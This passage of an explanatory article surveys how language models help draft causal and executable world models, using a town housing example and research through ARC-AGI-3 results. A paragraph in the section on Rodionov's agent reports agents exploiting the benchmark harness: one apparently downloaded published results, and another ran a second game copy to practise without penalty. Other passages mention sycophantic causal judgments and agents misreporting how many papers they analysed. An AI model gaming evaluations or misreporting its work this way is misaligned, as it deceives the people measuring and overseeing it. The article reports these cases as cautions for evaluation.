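| 4%, then 1% | 0 | 98 | 99 |
| 4%, then 1% | 0.5 | 98 | 100.5 |
| 4%, then 1% | 1 | 98 | 102 |
| 4%, then 1% | 1.5 | 98 | 103.5 |

When k is 0.5, the extra homes leave rents 1.5 points lower after two years than they would otherwise be. When k is 1, the benefit has disappeared by then, and when k is 1.5, rents end up higher. The same loop diagram fits all three cases, but drawing it was still useful because it led the council to ask about k.

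### Drafting step by step

The procedure is much the same for any of these forms, and a language model can help with each step.

1. Fix the question and its outcome. "What will happen to housing?" is too vague to show what belongs in the model. "How would the average advertised rent of a two-bedroom flat differ in two years if we permitted 4% instead of 1%?" names the action, the alternative, the outcome and the date.
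2. List the variables. Planning records, research papers and interviews with builders, letting agents and tenants will suggest far too many. Each one that stays needs a definition that someone could measure. "Demand", for example, might become the number of households looking for a home in the town.
3. Propose causal links. For each pair of variables, ask whether changing the first would change the second if everything else stayed the same. Ten variables allow 10 × 9 = 90 possible arrows. A committee will not discuss 90 arrows one by one, but a language model can consider them all.
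4. Give each link a sign and a strength, with a range for the strength and an estimate of the delay.
5. Attach the evidence. Each arrow should have a source, the passage that supports it, and a note on whether this is a trial, a comparison of towns or somebody's opinion. *A Research Agenda for Joint Epistemic Model Building* asks for the same discipline in simulations, where every parameter should trace back to a stated assumption.
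6. Check for missing causes and contradictions. For each arrow, ask what else might affect both ends of it. Where two sources disagree about a sign, record both.
7. Have people review the draft, first separately, so that the most confident person does not decide for everyone, and then together.

The last step can add knowledge that no document contains. Schoenberg and colleagues note that children, older adults, indigenous societies and people in places with little internet access have written little of what language models learn from. They also quote Forrester's view that first-hand knowledge of a system comes from living and working where people make its decisions. A tenant who has watched landlords respond to a new block of flats may know of a link that is missing from the council's papers.

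### Judging cause and effect from variable names

Researchers have studied the third step more than the others. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested whether language models could judge causes from the names of variables. Given the names "altitude" and "temperature", for example, a model can say that altitude affects temperature without seeing any measurements. That year, Matej Zečević and colleagues objected that language models are "causal parrots". According to the survey *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (2024), their argument is that training text already contains causal knowledge, which the models may recite without understanding what causes what in the case at hand. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues similarly thought, in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* (2023), that the models could answer from existing knowledge like a group of domain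 experts, but could not yet discover new knowledge or support high-stakes decisions precisely.

A language model that only repeats causal claims from its training text can still help draft a world model, because it can supply the well-established causes the draft needs. Repetition is a bigger problem for testing. If a language model has memorized the diagrams that researchers use as tests, its score is weak evidence of how well it would do on a new one.

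Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*. They gave a language model the name of a standard test diagram and a list of its variables, and asked for the links between them. The model reproduced every link in three small diagrams, called Asia, Cancer and Earthquake. It might have guessed the links from the variables' informative names. But when given only the name of the Cancer diagram, it also listed all the variables, which is hard to explain unless it had memorized them. When the researchers repeated the tests on four diagrams from recent scientific papers, most of the scores were at or near zero.

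To measure drafting itself, researchers compare a draft with a reference diagram. Precision is the share of the draft's links that are in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's links that are in the draft, and the F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If three of a draft's five links are among the four in the reference, the draft has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.67. A method that uses only a language model scored 0.93 on Asia but 0.54 on a new diagram of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 links.

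Lack of memorization may not explain the whole drop. Five experts drew the Alzheimer's diagram separately, and the final version kept the links that at least two of them included. The experts disagreed substantially, so a language model could lose marks for proposing a link that one specialist accepts. The researchers also used language models trained on data from before 2021, so that the diagrams would be new to them. Newer models may well score higher, so the difference between the two scores is more informative than the scores themselves.

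Adding data helped. Srivastava and colleagues passed the language model's diagram to the PC algorithm, which uses statistical tests to decide which variables have a direct link, and the combination scored 0.67 on the Alzheimer's diagram. The two sources of information make up for each other's weaknesses. If two variables X and Y move together, their joint distribution is the same whichever one is the cause:

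P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

Without further assumptions, the data cannot show which way the arrow points, but the meaning of the variables often does. The data can also show that a plausible link does not exist. However, for studies without available data, the researchers generated data from the experts' diagram, and such data suit a statistical method better than real measurements would.

*LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) instead disguises the variables, giving them less recognizable names before combining a language model's judgements with data. The combination raised F1 by 0.096 over the better of the two methods alone on Asia, but lowered it by 0.039 on a network with 18 variables. In an audit, Claude Opus 4.5 rated how easily someone could recognize each network and how much the wording revealed about its causes. Neither rating was associated with the gains, which is some evidence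 against memorization as the main explanation. But the ratings are a language model's opinions, and the paper leaves the question open.

Disguising the names too thoroughly removes the information that a language model works from. *DMCD* (2026) has a language model draft the links from descriptions of the variables, and one of its tests for memorization used neutral names such as X₁ and X₂. It concludes that the results are consistent with the model interpreting the descriptions. Removing the descriptions does not always separate interpretation from memorization, because some names, such as "ram_global_prct" for a computer's memory use, are informative by themselves. A council doesn't need to disguise anything in its actual draft, but it should expect better suggestions about interest rates than about a variable it has invented, such as "willingness of the planning office to negotiate".

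### Finding causes in documents

A council's documents rarely state their causal claims one by one. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because they mostly used short or simplified texts that stated each cause explicitly. They built a test from academic papers instead. The paper's first version, *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships* (2025), used texts that described between 5 and 140 events and up to 205 causal relationships. The best language model had an average F1 of 0.477. The models had trouble with links that a text only implied and with information scattered over many pages, both of which are common in planning reports. Newer models may do better, but output that scores near 0.5 needs a lot of correction.

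A language model's existing knowledge can also make it misread a document. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* that language models have difficulty combining reasoning with world knowledge when they infer causes in a story. If a local report describes an unusual case in which new flats pushed rents up, the council should check that the draft follows the report instead of the usual pattern.

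There is less evidence on how well language models estimate the strengths of causal links than on how well they identify the links. Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Linear-LLM-SCM*, call the estimation of effect sizes by language models underexplored. To test it, they take a finished causal diagram, split it into parts that each contain a variable and its direct causes, and ask a language model for the size of each effect. In the town example, this would mean asking for k, the number on which the council's decision depends. Until such tests show good results, the council should treat a language model's figure for k as a placeholder for a measurement.

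### AI-drafted system dynamics models

The sd-ai project tests language models on drafting whole models. Its open-source software connects language models to system dynamics tools. A user describes a problem and can add background documents and an existing diagram. The software then prompts a language model to return variables and signed links in a fixed format that modelling software can read.

In the project's first evaluation, Schoenberg and colleagues tested 11 language models. For half of the evaluation, they made up worlds from 56 nonsense nouns and described them in sentences of the form "the more X there are, the fewer Y there are". These worlds could not have been in any model's training data, and each description had one correct diagram. On average the models passed 49.6% of the 24 tests, although OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.5 passed them all. GPT-4o found every link but failed 14 tests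 because it got signs wrong. When less of one thing meant less of another, it wrote a minus instead of a plus, a mistake students also make.

In the other half, the models had to explain the American Revolutionary War or road rage, with instructions such as "at least 8 feedback loops" or "no more than 5 variables". The models failed these tests 66 times, 40 of them only because the diagram had too few loops. While developing sd-ai, the researchers had noticed that language models tended to draw long chains of causes that never led back to the start, so they had strengthened the instructions about feedback.

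*BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) reports a wider set of tests on seven newer language models. The tests cover three tools. One drafts causal loop diagrams, another drafts stock-and-flow models, and the third, Seldon, discusses a model with the user without changing it. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the seven language models.

| Task | Causal loop diagrams | Stock-and-flow models | Discussion |
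|---|---|---|---|
| Turn plain sentences into a model | 83–100% | 78–89% | |
| Add links to an existing model | 63–100% | 44–89% | |
| Include the mechanisms that experts consider essential | 0–33% | 33–67% | |
| Follow instructions about size and content | 67–89% | 33–67% | |
| Deal with errors in a model | | 0–43% | 71–100% |
| Explain a model's behaviour | | | 50–83% |
| Suggest steps for building a model | | | 50–100% |

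The row on essential mechanisms is the closest to what a council needs. A language model reads a short text about a real situation, such as a pandemic, and drafts a model. The draft passes if it includes every variable and link in a group that experts consider essential, with no penalty for extra content. Each tool has only three such tests, so a single test changes its score by 33 percentage points. The contrast with the first row is still plausible, because plain sentences contain the whole structure, while a short background text leaves some of it for the language model to supply. Metcalf and Schoenberg advise users to provide a list of variables, the loops they suspect and the limits of the system. That should improve the draft, but users who provide all this have already done the second step and part of the third.

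The tests gave the discussion tool and the drafting tool the same list of faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview explained every fault when it discussed the models but fixed none when it had to correct them. Metcalf and Schoenberg suggest giving the discussion tool's criticisms to the drafting tool as instructions, and building a model in small additions instead of all at once. They also found that the newest and most expensive language models were not consistently the best.

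*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) compares commercial models with open models that people can run on their own computers, using the causal loop tests. When a test set a maximum size, the commercial models added links beyond it 33% of the time and the open models 49%. The open models did worst at revising a diagram. They dropped existing links and invented others to close loops that the new text only hinted at, even when told to keep everything. Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick passed none of the eight revision tests, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed them all. Each result comes from a single random seed, so small differences between models mean little.

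In these tests, language models are more useful for finding faults in a model than for fixing them, but a reviewer can talk them out of a correct criticism. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) attributes much of the failure it reports to how language models respond under pressure, not to a lack of causal knowledge. If a councillor insists that a favourite link belongs in the model, the system's agreement is therefore not evidence for the link.

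### How Elicit represents evidence

Elicit, which makes software for searching and analysing scientific papers, has met many of these problems at a larger scale. The account below consists of the company's own claims.

In *Radically Better Reasoning*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Elicit co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller describes using Elicit to research treatments for a friend with cancer. After filtering, about 5,000 relevant papers remained. He doubts that a language model could reason coherently about all of them if they were just pasted into its input. He considers having the model maintain a set of linked notes a good start. But the friend had three kinds of questions: what is likely to happen, what would happen under chemotherapy or an immune therapy, and what would have happened if an earlier choice had been different. Stuhlmüller wants all the answers to follow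 from one coherent representation. Otherwise, each may sound reasonable but contradict the others, as the probabilities did in the Dutch book example.

He thinks the form of this representation should vary with the problem. To show how a drug works, he would use boxes and arrows, because one event in a cell must happen before the next. To plan Elicit's products, he would prefer a spreadsheet of users and margins over time, next to a diagram of which features depend on which. Much of the company's data about itself is in ordinary database tables. He thinks no single model captures everything about a real situation, so a language model should consult several.

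These two aims conflict. If the town keeps both a spreadsheet of rents and a causal diagram, and a new study changes the estimate of k, someone or something has to update both, or the council will get different answers depending on which one the system reads. Comparing rival models written in different modelling languages raises the same translation problem. Stuhlmüller calls this ongoing research and says Elicit has not solved it.

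The company says that its workflow is further along. Stuhlmüller says that he recently asked several AI agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he then asked how many they had analysed, the answer was fewer than 100. This is an anecdote about an informal trial, but it illustrates a real difficulty, since readers can't tell from a fluent report whether its author read 100 papers or 20.

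To address this, Elicit has its AI agent write a plan in a small programming language, such as "screen all these papers, then extract these data from each". Ordinary software then carries out the plan by calling a language model once for every paper, so the agent can choose the plan but cannot skip individual papers when it runs. Co-founder Jungwon Byun says that the same process will apply to the fifth document and the 9,999th, and that no other model can guarantee this. Stuhlmüller is more cautious in the same interview and mentions that Anthropic has launched a workflow feature with similar properties.

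Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, a post based on a talk Stuhlmüller gave in October 2025, shows an unfinished version of the software working on the question of what would happen if California tried to secede. The software asked which sources and outcomes mattered, then produced a table of possible outcomes with their probabilities and consequences. A user could open the plan behind the table or click an entry to see the supporting quotation.

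For the town, such a workflow would suit steps that require answering the same question for every document or every pair of variables. It guarantees only that each step ran. A language model can still misread a paper, and if it consistently misreads a common phrase, the error will recur across thousands of papers. If each entry includes a supporting quotation, someone who checks a sample can catch such errors.

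### Faults to look for in a draft

Invented links are the easiest fault to find. An arrow is suspect if no passage claims that one variable affects the other, even if a passage mentions both. Invented links often appear during revision, so the council should also compare the lists of arrows before and after each change. A few lines of code can do this, and will also show any arrows that have disappeared.

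Links copied from the consensus of the literature are harder to spot because they usually look right. To check for them, the council can have the language model draft the diagram again without the town's documents. Any arrow that appears in both drafts may have come from general knowledge rather than from those documents. It may well be true, but the council should look for local evidence before relying on it. The council should also trace where the papers got their claims. Ten papers that all cite one study of a large city amount to one piece of evidence, but a workflow that reads each paper separately could count that study ten times.

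Missing feedback is visible in the diagram. For example, if every arrow leads towards rents and none leads away, the draft implies that builders, landlords and new residents all ignore rents. Asking "who would notice this change, and what would they do?" about each variable will usually reveal the missing arrows. Instructing a language model to include more loops is riskier because it may invent them.

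A diagram can also hide weak evidence, because every arrow looks equally certain. In the Alzheimer's diagram, a link that two of the five experts had drawn counted as much as one that all five had drawn. The council can avoid this by writing beside each arrow how many reviewers accepted it and what kind of evidence supports it. It might then notice that only one letting agent's opinion supports the link from new homes to new residents, even though the strength of that link determines whether rents end up higher or lower.

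## Writing the model as a program

A causal loop diagram shows the council what affects what, but someone still has to work out each answer. If the model is a program, a computer can do this. The council can run the program on past years to see how well it would have predicted them, and edit it where it did badly. A planning algorithm can run it thousands of times with different amounts of building and pick the amount that works best. Language models are also well suited to writing programs, because they have learned from large amounts of code.

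A program can run without errors and still be wrong about the world, as a program built on the analyst's straight line would be. So it matters where the language model gets the program's contents. It can translate a description of the situation, such as a planning report, or work from a record of what happened when somebody acted.

### Programs from a description

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposes using a language model to translate ordinary sentences into a probabilistic program, then using that program for the reasoning. In one example, the program models a series of tug-of-war matches. It gives each player an unknown strength, lets players slack off in some matches, and awards each match to the team that pulls harder. The language model turns a report that one player beat another into a line of evidence, and a question about the winner's strength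 into a query. An inference procedure then computes the answer, allowing for the chance that the loser was slacking off. The paper is mostly a proposal with demonstrations, and in this example the researchers wrote the rules of the contest themselves.

The town can show how such a program works. Suppose a local report mentions that rents rose 2% last year, when the town added 1% to its homes, and that a large employer may have moved in. The council wants to know how likely rents are to fall by at least 2% if it permits 4% this year. A language model might write the following program, in which all the numbers are invented:

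```
employer = flip(0.2)               # true 20% of the time
demand   = 3 if employer else 2

function rent_change(homes_added):
    luck = pick from (-1, 0, +1) with chances (0.25, 0.5, 0.25)
    return demand - homes_added + luck

condition:  rent_change(1) == 2    # last year, from the report
query:      rent_change(4) <= -2   # this year, if the council permits 4%
```

The program draws new luck for each year, but the employer is either there in both years or in neither.

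The simplest way to get an answer is to run the program many times and throw away the runs that contradict the evidence. Of 1,000 runs, about 200 have an employer, and last year's rents match the report in half of those, leaving 100. About 800 runs have no employer, and a quarter of those match, leaving 200. The evidence raises the chance of an employer from 20% to 33%. Rents then fall by at least 2% in 25 of the 100 runs with an employer and in 150 of the 200 without one, so the answer is 175/300, or 58%. Without last year's figure, it would have been 65%.

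Now suppose a councillor thinks the employer would raise demand to 4, and changes that number in the program. The probability of a large fall in rents rises to 60%, even though higher demand pushes rents up. With that much demand, rents would probably have risen by more than 2% last year, so only 50 of the runs with an employer now match the report. People easily overlook effects like this when they reason in words.

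Throwing runs away wastes more computation as evidence accumulates. Here, one year's figure leaves 30% of the runs. If the council had ten figures, and each ruled out 70% of the remaining runs, only about six runs in a million would be left. Practical inference procedures therefore concentrate on values that fit the evidence.

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, called a Model Synthesis Architecture, in which a language model writes the whole program. The language model reads a description of a situation, recalls relevant background knowledge, and writes a small probabilistic program for that situation alone. Nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter to a sports match or a housing market, but a language model can often pick out the relevant ones. An inference procedure then computes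 every answer from the same program, so the answers avoid the contradictions of the Dutch book experiments, apart from small sampling errors.

The researchers tested the system on short stories about sporting events, some with details that introduced new causes, and compared its judgements with those of people who read the same stories. They also had the language model answer without a program, both directly and after reasoning step by step. The system with programs came closer to people's judgements than the language model alone did in either condition. Every condition used the same language model, so the programs probably account for the difference. But people misjudge probabilities, so closer agreement with them does not show that the programs gave more accurate answers.

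In the council example, the numbers are the weak point. The language model turned the report's statement that an employer "may" have arrived into a probability of 0.2. One check is to have the model write the program ten times from the same report. If the answers range from 30% to 80%, the report does not contain enough information to settle the question, however precise each answer looks.

### Programs from observation

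Without a description, an agent has to find out how its environment works by acting in it. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder*, built an agent that does this in a loop:

1. Act in the environment and record each transition, which consists of the state s, the action a, the next state s′ and any reward r.
2. Have a language model write a Python function T that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and a function R that returns the reward.
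3. Run both functions on every recorded transition. The program passes if T(s, a) = s′ and R returns r every time.
4. Where the program fails, show the language model the failed transition and have it repair the code.
5. Search the program for a series of actions that earns a reward, carry it out, and record what happens.

Before the agent has received any reward, a program that never gives one fits every transition recorded so far. An agent that believed this program would have no reason to try anything. WorldCoder therefore also requires the program to include some way of reaching the goal. The language model has to guess what might work, and the agent tries it. If the guess is wrong, the failed attempt is added to the record and rules that program out.

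Tang, Key and Ellis tested the agent in grid worlds, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and on household tasks described in text. It needed fewer actions than deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. It also needed less computation than agents that call a language model before each action, because an ordinary search algorithm can plan with the program once it is correct. When the environment changed, the agent could edit its existing code instead of starting again.

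WorldCoder's program predicts one definite next state, so it cannot represent chance, and one false rule can make it fail everywhere. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) have the language model write many small programs instead, each covering one regularity, such as how a ball bounces off a paddle. Each of these "experts" gives a probability for every possible next observation, and the system multiplies them together:

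p(next | history, action) ∝ Π pᵢ(next | history, action)^wᵢ

The weight wᵢ sets how much expert i counts, and the system fits the weights to the recorded data. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance that the ball will move up and another gives 60%. With both weights at 1, the products are 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for up and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for down, so the combined chance of up is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or 86%. If the second expert is often wrong, its weight falls towards 0 and the combined chance moves back towards 80%. The system can therefore drop a bad rule without rewriting the rest. The researchers report that the system learned usable models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from few observations, and that an agent planning with these models also coped with levels it had not seen.

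In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) give a language model the written rules of a board or card game and some recorded play, and the model writes functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state and recognize the end of the game. A search algorithm then chooses moves by simulating many continuations. For card games, the language model also writes a function that infers which hidden cards are consistent with the play so far. The researchers tested this agent on ten games, including four they had invented. In nine of the ten, it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model. A stronger model would presumably play better unaided, but it would probably also write better programs, so this result alone does not show whether the advantage will last.

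### ARC-AGI-3 and its early failures

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has produced more evidence on this question than any other. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs AI tests, released it in March 2026. It consists of 135 small turn-based games with several levels each and no instructions, so players must work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. AutumnBench also hides the rules, but it lets systems explore without penalty, whereas every action in ARC-AGI-3 affects the score.

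According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each completed level compares the number of actions the system used with the number a competent first-time player needed:

level score = min(1, human actions / AI actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Reasoning and running programs do not lower the score, which favours a system that can try out moves in its own model. People without training could solve all the games, but at launch no frontier model reached 1%.

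Scores depend on which games are used. Anyone can run the 25 public games and report a result, but the benchmark's designers consider these games easier than the rest. ARC Prize runs its own tests on a "semi-private" set that it does not publish. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, sends its actions back to the game and controls what it can remember.

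ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set. Coding tools compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings. The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out the rule behind it. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw by step 4 that one action rotated a container and by step 6 that another poured paint, but it never combined them to copy the target picture. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout. Sometimes they finished a level without learning a rule they needed for the next. Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one but did not commit to it.

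The harness may have caused some of these apparent failures to build a world model, since a system that has lost its theory can look like one that never formed any. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than GPT-5.5, scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. However, OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, and it did not rerun the models in ARC Prize's analysis.

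### Rodionov's agent

An agent that keeps its world model in a file does not depend on the harness to store it. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (May 2026), Rodionov tested this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A coding agent is a language model with tools for writing files, running programs and reading their output. The agent received no information about particular games, only empty templates for a program that computes the effect of each action, draws the resulting screen and plans a solution.

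Rodionov also supplied programs to check the agent's work. One replayed all the recorded actions in the agent's model and compared each predicted screen with the real one. Another tested whether the agent's planner could solve completed levels inside the model. A third carried out a plan in the real game and stopped at the first screen that differed from the prediction. Between stretches of play, a simple control program prompted the agent to simplify its code by replacing special cases with general rules.

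The agent solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, with a mean score of 58.12%, and 8 with GPT-5.4, with a mean of 41.29%. Seven of the GPT-5.5 runs stopped early for technical reasons. Rodionov kept the scores they had reached because repeating only those runs would have discarded bad results more often than good ones, since hard games take longer and are more likely to be interrupted.

Scores varied widely between games. On one game, the weaker GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.8%. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes committed to a wrong model too early, then kept refining it instead of considering alternatives. If so, writing the theory as a program did not prevent the problem that ARC Prize found in Opus 4.7.

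He also found that agents had exploited earlier versions of his harness. One worked out which game it was playing and appears to have downloaded a published record of results. Another appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. He excluded these results and closed the loopholes, but the exploits are a reason to be cautious about self-reported scores from less careful tests.

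### Which parts helped

The May agent combined several ideas, so it was unclear from its scores which of them mattered. In July, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions. The first had to keep a written description of the game's rules but no program. The second also had to maintain an executable model and a planner. The third added regular instructions to simplify them. The fourth added exact replay checks and the templates and checking programs they required. All four could write and run Python at any time, so the first, text-only version could still use throwaway scripts.

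The table gives the mean score on the 25 public games and, in brackets, the number of weighted tokens used, in millions. The weights follow OpenAI's prices, with an output token counting as 1, a new input token as 1/6 and a stored input token as 1/60. "High", "xhigh" and "max" are settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Model and effort | Text only | Plus executable model | Plus simplification | Plus exact replay |
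|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 (81) | 33.5 (66) | 30.6 (127) | 39.2 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 (98) | 44.7 (104) | 53.1 (177) | 53.7 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 (63) | 51.2 (54) | 58.4 (138) | 65.6 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 (68) | 69.7 (74) | 73.1 (163) | 74.8 (222) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 92.3 (32) | not tested | not tested | 99.0 (91) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0 (31) | not tested | not tested | 98.8 (103) |

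The tests with GPT-5.6 Sol used an updated harness, so their scores are comparable only within the same row. The cost figures for that model use the older models' price weights, not its actual prices.

Requiring an executable model did not consistently help by itself. It raised the score by 4 points in one setting, made almost no difference in another, and lowered it by 3 and 8 points with GPT-5.5. Rodionov thinks that maintaining a simulator took effort away from solving the game. Instructions to simplify the model raised the score by 3 to 8 points in three settings but lowered it by 3 with GPT-5.4 at high effort, perhaps because a weaker agent damages a half-correct model when rewriting it. The version with exact replay scored highest in every setting, beating the version without it by 0.6 to 8.6 points, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many weighted tokens as text alone in the four main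 settings.

Small differences in the table may be luck, since each score comes from a single attempt at each game. On one game, the version with exact replay scored 4.8% with GPT-5.5 at xhigh but between 48% and 100% in the other three main settings. A drop from 100% to 5% on one game lowers the mean of 25 games by 3.8 points, which is more than some of the differences between versions. The version with exact replay came first in all four main settings, which is better evidence. If all four versions were equally good, a given version would do so only once in 256 times. But it also had fixed templates and ready-made tools, so replay may not explain all of its lead.

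The choice of model mattered more than any of these methods. The average score across the four versions rose from 34% with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 73% with GPT-5.5 at xhigh.

### Strong scores without instructions to write a model

With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text-only agent completed all 183 levels of the public games in 10,111 actions, compared with a human baseline totaling 17,135. Rodionov concludes that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete these games efficiently without a required executable model, simplification or exact replay. He warns that it may have learned about the games in training, because OpenAI released it after they became public.

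Later results from ARC Prize's own tests avoid the problem of public games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set, one for each harness. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and compressed long conversations, the two features OpenAI had asked for. This table lists the main results separately.

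| Model and set-up | Games | Tested by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard harness | Semi-private | ARC Prize | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard harness | Public | OpenAI | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning kept and history summarized | Public | OpenAI | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, coding agent with text only | Public | Rodionov | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, coding agent with exact replay | Public | Rodionov | 98.8% |
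| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | Semi-private | ARC Prize | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | Semi-private | ARC Prize | 99.9% |

The last figure in the table came from both a better model and a better harness than the first, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, but much of the press compared the two directly. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

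On the same public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 38% to 96% when it worked as a coding agent without being required to write a program. Exact replay added less than 3 further points. Access to files and Python may explain much of the larger gain, but Rodionov's set-up also prompted the agent to analyse its failures, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of code.

By 20 November 2026, GPT-6.2 led ARC Prize's *Results* page with 100%. Gemini 4 Carbon had 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 had 97.7%. These may not be standard-harness scores, because the page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, close to its Provider Adapter result. Other recent models still scored very low, such as the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 5.8%.

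Self-reported results show that many methods can achieve top scores on the public games. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, Tycho scores 100%. It can have a separate agent build an executable model and try to prove it wrong before the system uses it to plan. Retrodict scores 99.9% and requires the agent's proposed rules to account for the recorded history before it takes further actions. But other systems that write executable models score 78%, 38% and 20%, and one of them, DreamTeam, cost $18,000 to run. These systems use different language models, so the ranking is weak evidence about the value of writing programs. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* credits its score to a minimal, general-purpose agent toolkit, but this is a company's claim about its own product.

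Some evidence also comes from small models. ARC Prize (2026) describes the three leading entries at the first milestone of its public competition, which uses hidden games. The winner, The Duck, ran a 27-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen and let it write and run Python as it played. The second and third entries had a model look at the screen and name its next actions, without writing code. Tufa Labs, which developed The Duck, found that its model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised. This agrees with Rodionov's finding that code can be useful even when the model isn't required to build a complete simulator.

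### Do strong agents write models unprompted?

GPT-6 Astra did write down something like a world model. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra had invented a compact notation for the games in its notes, with symbols for objects, positions, controls and planned moves. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. The notation covered much of what a program's state variables would contain, but a computer could not run it.

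In another test, a harness called PRO-LONG let Astra run code. Astra wrote programs to read the board, track the state of the game and search for solutions. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. This process resembles WorldCoder's loop. ARC Prize does not report whether the harness's instructions asked for such programs, so it is unclear whether Astra would write them unprompted.

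Now that scores are near 100%, the number of actions is a better measure of how much an explicit model helps. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with exact replay completed every public level in 7,758 actions, 23% fewer than the text-only agent. It used about 73 million more weighted tokens, or roughly 31,000 for each action it saved. Saving actions isn't worth that much computation in a game that is free to play. For the council, though, each action is a year of irreversible construction, so avoiding one mistake would be worth a great deal of computation.

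The benchmark also rewards an agent for winning whether or not anyone can follow how it won. Astra's best score came from a harness that preserved reasoning ARC Prize could not see. A council could not question such reasoning, so an explicit model could be worth having even if it didn't raise the agent's score, provided the agent used it to reach its answer and did not write it afterwards as a justification.

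### What exact replay cannot show

A replay check tests a program only on what the agent has already done. Suppose a game has 10 states and 4 actions, and the agent has tried 30 of the 40 combinations of state and action. Each of the remaining 10 could lead to any of the 10 states, so 10¹⁰, or ten billion, sets of rules reproduce the history exactly. They differ only in what they predict for the 10 untried combinations, but any plan to reach a state the agent has not visited must include at least one of them.

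In one attempt that ARC Prize analysed, Opus 4.7 completed the first level of a game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake did not matter, and completing it made the belief look right. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets until the attempt failed.

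At the extreme, a program could store every recorded screen and play the screens back in order. It would pass a replay check but could not predict anything new. Rodionov lets his agent do a mild form of this by overriding a visual detail that its program cannot explain. To guard against misuse, the checker issues a warning for each override, and the instructions tell the agent to replace it later with a proper rule.

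Preferring simple programs rules out many such cheats. The principle of minimum description length recommends the model that makes this total smallest:

length of the program + length of the corrections needed to reproduce the data exactly

A program that stores the whole history is about as long as the history itself, but one general rule may replace hundreds of recorded screens. Rodionov applies the idea loosely, with instructions to simplify but no calculation of the total. The shorter program may still be the wrong one, and some competing models, such as the council's equation and its rival, are about equally short.

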